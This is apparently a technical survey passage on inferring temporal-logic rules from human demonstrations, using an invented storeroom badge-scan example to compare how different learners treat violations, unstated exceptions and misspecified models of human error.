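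In the grocery task, the learner ignored nine irrelevant objects, and the real arm then used the learned formula in a room with different furniture. But Chou and colleagues limited the search to a fixed supply of operators, which consisted of exactly those in the true formula plus one spare "eventually". They had defined some of these operators for such tasks. The learner still had to choose among 15 propositions and work out how to connect them, but this is much easier than searching all LTL formulas.

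Every demonstration in these tests was successful, so they measure tolerance for inefficiency alone.

### One worker who breaks the rule

Suppose four workers take the 10-metre route around a forbidden patch and a fifth cuts across it. The solver requires every demonstration to satisfy the formula, even in the version that tolerates errors in the KKT conditions. The fifth demonstration therefore makes the true formula infeasible, as it would for any exact learner.

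Changing δ does not help. Any formula that accepts the fifth worker's 8-metre route permits a route 20% shorter than the one the others took. With δ = 0.1, the other four are then too inefficient, so no formula of any size fits all five workers and the search never ends. With δ = 0.25 or more, the program can infer that there is no forbidden patch. If the fifth worker had started from another door, her route would not be an alternative for the other four, and the program might instead find a formula with a special case for her.

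The allowance fails because it covers only extra cost, and the fifth worker's route cost less than any compliant one. Violations often do, since people tend to break rules that are costly to follow.

### "Suboptimal" and "violating"

The meaning of "suboptimal" depends on what the demonstrator is optimising, so a method that handles suboptimal demonstrations may not handle violations. In Chou and colleagues' work, the demonstrator minimises cost among compliant routes, so a suboptimal demonstration is still compliant. In the maximum causal entropy model, the reward is for satisfying the rule, so a suboptimal choice makes a violation more likely. Puranic and colleagues' imperfect demonstrations include some that hit obstacles.

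Costly compliance and rule violations also affect learners differently. When the person walks twice round the building before scanning her badge and going in, a learner with a fixed error probability gives her trace the same weight as any other compliant trace. Chou and colleagues' learner, with a small δ, searches for a rule that required the walk. When someone enters before scanning, the fixed-error learner lowers the strict rule's score, while Chou and colleagues' learner eliminates the rule.

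Both versions of the paper list robustness to mislabelled demonstrations as future work. The later MaxSAT learner tolerates wrong labels, and the method of Fahim and colleagues tolerates faulty recordings, but neither uses the demonstrator's costs as evidence.

One possible extension would let the cost-based learner ignore a limited number of demonstrations. In the hall, ignoring the fifth worker would restore the true rule. But the demonstration that looks most wasteful may be the only evidence for part of the rule. In the mug-and-coffee task, the learner could ignore the robot that doubled back and return the formula that lacks the rule about order, which is the same size as the true formula and fits the remaining demonstration equally well.

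## Telling an error from an unstated exception

All three people who entered the storeroom before scanning did so during an alarm. They broke the site's rule if it is the strict rule, ¬enter **U** scan, but obeyed it if it is the exception rule, alarm ∨ (¬enter **U** scan). The storeroom data are invented, so the scores below are illustrative, not published results. Each score comes from applying a method's formula to the same twenty accepted traces, with alarms sounding on 15% of visits.

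### Opposite answers from the same traces

With a fixed error probability of 0.05, the exception rule's log-likelihood is 8.8 nats higher than that of the rule without the exception, before any prior penalty for its extra length. The likelihood depends only on the number of misfits, so a rule that excused those three people by name, without mentioning the alarm, would have the same advantage.

The plain maximum-entropy score slightly favours the error explanation, with 31.0 nats for the strict rule and about 29.0 for the exception rule. The exception rule scores lower because alarms raise its chance rate to 0.235, compared with 0.10 for the strict rule.

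The result reverses again if we treat the alarm as outside the demonstrator's control. The exception rule then scores 39.1 nats and the strict rule 31.0, because the frequency of alarms no longer lowers the exception rule's score. If the same three people had scanned first despite the alarm, the strict rule would have fitted every trace and led by 6.9 nats.

Of the three storeroom rules, the MaxSAT learner (which also uses the ten rejected traces) returns the exception rule when κ is below 0.10 and the strict rule when κ is between 0.10 and one third. By setting κ, the user therefore chooses the rule before the program reads any data.

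Of these scores, the causal one rests on the most reasonable assumption about alarms, since staff do not set them off to comply. But it compares the exception rule with only one kind of error, lapses that are no more common during an alarm than at any other time.

### How each method handles a cluster

| Method | What may be wrong | Are errors independent? | Does the size of a violation matter? | Needed in advance | Three violations in one context |
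|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed error probability (Shah and colleagues) | action or label | yes, between traces | no | ε, templates, propositions | counts three errors; every formula that accepts the traces gains equally |
| Plain maximum entropy (Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues) | action | yes, between traces | no | candidates, chance rates | counts three errors; an exception scores worse if its condition is common |
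| Maximum causal entropy (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia) | action, including bad luck | yes, at each choice | no, but it matters how avoidable it was | candidates, outcome probabilities | favours an exception if a candidate names the condition |
| Violation costs and weighted norms (Kasenberg and Scheutz) | action or priority | yes, in the weighted version | yes, by number of steps | environment; for weights, every norm | explains them if the competing norm is on the list |
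| MaxSAT (Gaglione and colleagues) | label | no probabilities, but every label counts separately | no | κ, rejected traces | ignores them while all misfits stay within κ |
| Trace groups (Fahim and colleagues) | recording, and some labels | corrects each trace separately | only above *k* readings | *k*, κ, rejected traces | can alter each trace until the strict rule fits |
| Robustness margins in STL | action or recording | usually yes | yes, by distance from the threshold | units, penalty, often a template | loosens the threshold or treats all three as outliers |
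| Costly compliance (Chou and colleagues) | cost only | allows no violations | no, any violation rules the formula out | δ, how the robot moves, propositions | eliminates the strict rule |

None of these methods separates a permitted early entry from an error that alarms make more common. An alarm could increase almost every kind of error. People panic and forget their badges, and the crowd at the door pushes harder. The badge reader might restart and log scans late. A reviewer who only cares that everyone got out safely might accept every trace from that day.

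The alarm might also have left people no choice. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) shows that a wrong assumption about what the demonstrator could have done can badly mislead a learner.

In the paper's example, a person could not judge a cheaper package on its merits, and a robot that does not realise this learns that the person values flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the robot updates strongly towards the opposite of the true reward. If the storeroom's reader stops working when an alarm starts, going in without scanning is not evidence of whether the rule applies.

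### Why more data may not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) study the general version of this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner *p*, a function that turns a reward into behaviour, mistakes included. An observer sees only the behaviour π and looks for a pair (*p*, R) with *p*(R) = π.

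"Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents" first proves that any reward function R is compatible with any behaviour π, because some planner always maps R to π. One such planner ignores its input and always produces π. The theorem assumes that the observer already knows the person's behaviour perfectly, so watching for longer cannot help.

An obvious response is to prefer the simplest pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs the pair. No compatible pair can be much simpler than π itself, because applying *p* to R produces π. But three absurd pairs are almost as simple as π:

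- a reward of zero everywhere, with a planner that always produces π;
- a reward of 1 for whatever the person does, with a planner that takes the best immediate action;
- a reward of −1 for whatever the person does, with a planner that takes the worst immediate action.

Changing the sign of both the reward and the planner's response to it leaves the behaviour the same and barely lengthens the program, so a preference for simpler programs cannot distinguish a person's goals from their exact opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without a proof, that a realistic pair of planner and reward is more complex than the absurd pairs, because it has to include facts such as why anchoring bias seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

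The first theorem carries over to formulas. Suppose that people always scan first on ordinary visits and always enter first during alarms. At least four accounts predict exactly this:

- the exception rule, with people who obey it;
- the strict rule, with people who panic whenever an alarm sounds;
- the formula *true*, with people who act from habit;
- the negation of the exception rule, with people who break it on every visit.

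Each account gives the observed pattern a probability of 1, so a thousand more visits would not distinguish between them. A penalty on the length of the formula would favour the wrong accounts, because the second one puts the word "alarm" in the description of the errors, where the penalty does not apply, instead of in the formula.

The simplicity result carries over less well. It holds only up to a constant that depends on the programming language, and the strict and exception rules differ by just two subformulas. With a difference that small, the choice of language could change which rule is shorter, so the theorem does not predict which rule a particular length penalty would select.

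Specification learners avoid the problem by fixing a model of errors in advance. If the model makes lapses equally likely with and without an alarm, the strict rule cannot explain lapses during every alarm and none at other times, so the data favor a rule with an exception for alarms. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues also require demonstrators to do better than chance. They added this requirement to stop a formula from tying with its negation, but it also excludes people who try to break the rule. Armstrong and Mindermann call such commitments normative assumptions. Observations alone cannot justify them, although people seem to share many of them when they judge one another.

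A good fit does not show that the assumed account of errors is right. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, a 2025 paper on inferring rewards, points out that any behaviour which gives every action some probability has a maximum-entropy explanation, but the reward in that explanation need not be the person's own. Specifications are less flexible because they give a reward of 1 or 0 for the whole trace. They cannot reproduce every pattern of behaviour, so a poor fit can at least reveal that the account of errors is wrong.

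### When the model of the demonstrator is wrong

The main results on wrong demonstrator models concern rewards, so their conditions matter when applying them to formulas. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked when a learner with a wrong model of the demonstrator still infers the correct best policies from unlimited data. A learner that assumes Boltzmann-rational behaviour does so if the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often, but a learner that assumes perfect behaviour has no such guarantee if its model is wrong in any way.

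If the strict rule is true in the storeroom and panic causes early entry on 40% of alarm visits, most people still scan first and that condition holds. If panic causes early entry on nearly every alarm visit, the most common action is wrong and the guarantee no longer applies. Three early entries out of three look more like the second case.

If a learner must rank all policies correctly, not just find the best ones, the Boltzmann and causal-entropy models tolerate a wrong rationality coefficient but no other error in the model. This tolerance may not extend to learning formulas. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that an expert who is twice as consistent as the learner assumes acts like one with a doubled reward. A reward learner can therefore absorb the mistake by rescaling the reward. A specification's reward cannot be rescaled, so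 DISS, an automaton search that fixes the coefficient at 10, cannot correct itself this way if the true value is 5.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the error in an inferred reward on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that two rewards rank all policies identically. For the Boltzmann and causal-entropy models, an arbitrarily small change in behaviour can produce an error arbitrarily close to 1. If the discount factor or the outcome probabilities are even slightly wrong, no error below 0.5 can be guaranteed, and two rewards that far apart are nearly unrelated. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise reports that none of the three standard models is robust to small perturbations.

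These are worst cases over a very large set of rewards, and Skalse and Abate say that a smaller set might avoid some of them. A short list of formulas is much smaller. If every candidate predicts clearly different behaviour, a small enough mistake in the model will not change which one is selected. Exceptions are harder to identify because they often concern rare situations. If alarms sound on 1% of visits, the strict rule and the rule with an exception make the same predictions on the other 99%, so a model that misdescribes people's behaviour on 1% of visits can select the wrong rule.

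Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They also prove a negative result, in which a tiny bias produces a large error, but the bias has to affect precisely the actions in the data set. Under further conditions they prove that

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/*c*) × average KL divergence between the real and assumed behaviour.

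Making a model half as wrong by this measure halves the maximum error. The bound requires a unique best-fitting reward and a positive constant *c*, which exists if the log-probability of each action is strongly concave in the reward parameters. Roughly, this means that once raising a parameter makes an action less likely, raising it further must never make that action more likely. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates this condition.

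They tested the bound on simulated people who were short-sighted, overestimated their control or were still learning. They also trained a program to imitate ten people playing a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The error in the inferred position of the pad fell as the assumed model came closer to the imitated play.

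Skalse and Abate object that two rewards can be close under Hong and colleagues' distance measure yet rank policies in opposite orders, and that most real problems do not have a unique best reward. Hong and colleagues' experiments are still good evidence that ordinary biases need not be disastrous when the learner is estimating one number. But the storeroom learner has to choose between two formulas, with no intermediate option. The bound does not cover that choice, and neither does the assumption in *Inferring Transferable Rewards* that a nearby reward explains a slightly mistaken expert in every environment.

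Assuming the wrong kind of error can harm inference more than the errors themselves. *Human irrationality* (2021) found in simulations that using a Boltzmann model for people with other biases harmed inference far more than those biases did when the learner knew about them. One simulated person looked only a few steps ahead and took a nearby reward because she could not see a better one farther away. The Boltzmann learner inferred that the nearby reward was not much worse than the distant one.

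Fitting the wrong model can also make correct behavior look like error. *Bias or Optimality?* (2025) fitted a standard learning model to a simulated agent that updated its beliefs correctly by Bayes' theorem. The fitted model showed the positivity and confirmation biases that researchers often report in people. The agent's learning rate fell as it gained experience, but the model assumed a constant rate, so the difference appeared as bias. Similarly, if the site has an alarm policy, fitting the strict rule gives a 15% error rate for people who made no mistakes.

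### Does the error rate change with the context?

A direct test for a cluster compares one error rate for all visits with separate rates for alarm and non-alarm visits. If every error rate between 0 and 1 is equally probable beforehand, the probability of violations on exactly the three alarm visits is 1/23,940 with one rate and 1/4 × 1/18 = 1/72 with separate rates. The storeroom data are therefore about 330 times as probable if the rate depends on the alarm.

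This comparison penalizes the extra rate, since separate rates spread their probability over more possible results, but it doesn't correct for the number of contexts the designer tried. If the log contained 100 irrelevant propositions, each true on three random visits, there would be an 8% chance that at least one matched the violations exactly.

More demonstrations in the same context help a lot. The ratio would be only 9.5 with a single alarm visit and one early entry, but about 19,000 with early entries on all six of six alarm visits. The visits need to be separate events, though. If the three people all came in during one fire drill, each following the person in front, they would provide little more evidence than one visit.

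Time is another context to check, because people make more mistakes when they are new to a task. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that several earlier models of human error assume that a person's behaviour never changes. If all three alarms sounded in the site's first week, inexperience would explain the cluster just as well as an alarm policy would.

A learner could let the error rate in its noise model depend on context. In work on training AI systems from human feedback, *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) varies the rationality coefficient with context instead of using a single value. In the storeroom example, this would describe panic well, but if the error rate during alarms is a free parameter, the strict rule fits the data as well as the rule with an exception. The test can establish that alarms matter, but not whether early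 entry during an alarm is allowed or is an error the alarm causes.

One way to tell an error from an unstated exception is to measure errors where the rule is known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) learns the connection between behaviour and reward from tasks whose rewards are known, then applies it to new tasks. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) starts from a known reward and recovers the attention biases of simulated drivers from sets of 80 trajectories. The storeroom's owner could record a second door where the written policy requires a scan even during alarms. If people enter early there on 20% of alarm visits, the chance that panic would produce three early entries out of three is 0.8%. If they enter early on 90%, the chance is 73%, and three early entries at the storeroom are little evidence of an exception in its policy. This comparison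 only works if people behave alike at both doors.

Motive also helps distinguish an error from an unstated exception. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (2019) models observers who treat norms and desires as competing causes of an action and infer both together. An urgent desire explains why the three people skipped the scan if they ran in to fetch a fire extinguisher, but if they strolled in for printer paper, they probably thought the rule did not apply.

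### Asking the demonstrator

Asking the teacher to label a trace is usually quicker than collecting more traces with alarms. The strict and exception rules give different labels to the trace {alarm}, {alarm, enter}, {alarm, scan}, so a correct label decides between them. If she has a 5% chance of error, her answer shifts the log-odds between the two rules by ln 19, or about 2.9 nats. Asking her again adds less evidence, because she may repeat the same mistake.

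The word "acceptable" can still be ambiguous. A supervisor might accept the trace because the policy permits it, or because she would forgive anyone who forgot a badge in a fire. "Does the policy allow this?" is therefore a better question here than "Is this all right?" Roy and Huang's active learner also lets the teacher answer questions in natural language when she can.

The site could also ask for a demonstration. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot asks for new demonstrations focused on features people may have neglected earlier. The learner assigns high rationality to the features it asked about and low rationality to the rest, so that it does not overinterpret details the person was ignoring. The researchers tuned these settings with simulated feedback, and real people may respond less predictably.

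A staged alarm would be especially informative in the storeroom. Panic is unlikely in a rehearsal, so it would probably not explain why people still enter before scanning when a trainer asks them to show the proper procedure. If a careful demonstration has a 1% chance of error, each early entry adds ln 99, or about 4.6 nats, of evidence for the exception rule.

### Sanctions and corrections

Other people's reactions can show whether an action was an error or an unstated exception, without anyone having to ask. With the very high sanction rates that Cranefield and colleagues assume, an unpunished early entry is about 50 times as probable if it was permitted as if it was forbidden, and three in a row are more than 120,000 times as probable.

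Those rates are probably much too high for an emergency, when supervisors are busy. If only 20% of real violations led to a reprimand, three unpunished entries would be less than twice as probable under the rule with the exception as under the rule without it. The learner therefore needs to know how often violations are punished during alarms, and the rate on ordinary days may be a poor estimate of that. A reprimand is more informative than silence, because people are rarely reprimanded for following the policy.

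People also sometimes correct themselves. Somebody who walks back out, scans and enters again seems to think she made a mistake. The three people in the storeroom scanned after going in, which could be either a late correction or what the alarm policy requires.

### How common exceptions are

A prior over exceptions gives the probability that a rule of this kind has one. Suppose the designer believes that one site rule in five has an unstated exception, and that 100 conditions are equally likely to be the reason. The alarm exception then starts at odds of 1 to 400 against a rule with no exception. With a fixed error probability of 0.05, the data multiply those odds by 6,859, which brings them to about 17 to 1 in favor of the alarm exception.

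With 10,000 possible conditions, the exception would end up about one-sixth as probable as the strict rule. If each condition held on three random visits, around nine irrelevant ones would also match the violations by coincidence. The matching exceptions together would then be more probable than the strict rule, although no single one would be. A length penalty does not capture how plausible each exception is, because it penalizes "unless an alarm is sounding" and "unless the light flickers" equally, though sites have policies about alarms and not about flickering lights.

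The designer can sometimes keep more than one formula. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) derives bounds that cover every behaviour consistent with what an observer has seen. A door controller could similarly keep both storeroom rules, which agree whenever no alarm is sounding. During an alarm, it would compare the expected harm of the two possible mistakes. If locking someone out in a fire is 100 times as bad as letting someone in unscanned, the door should open even when the exception rule has only a 2% chance of being right.
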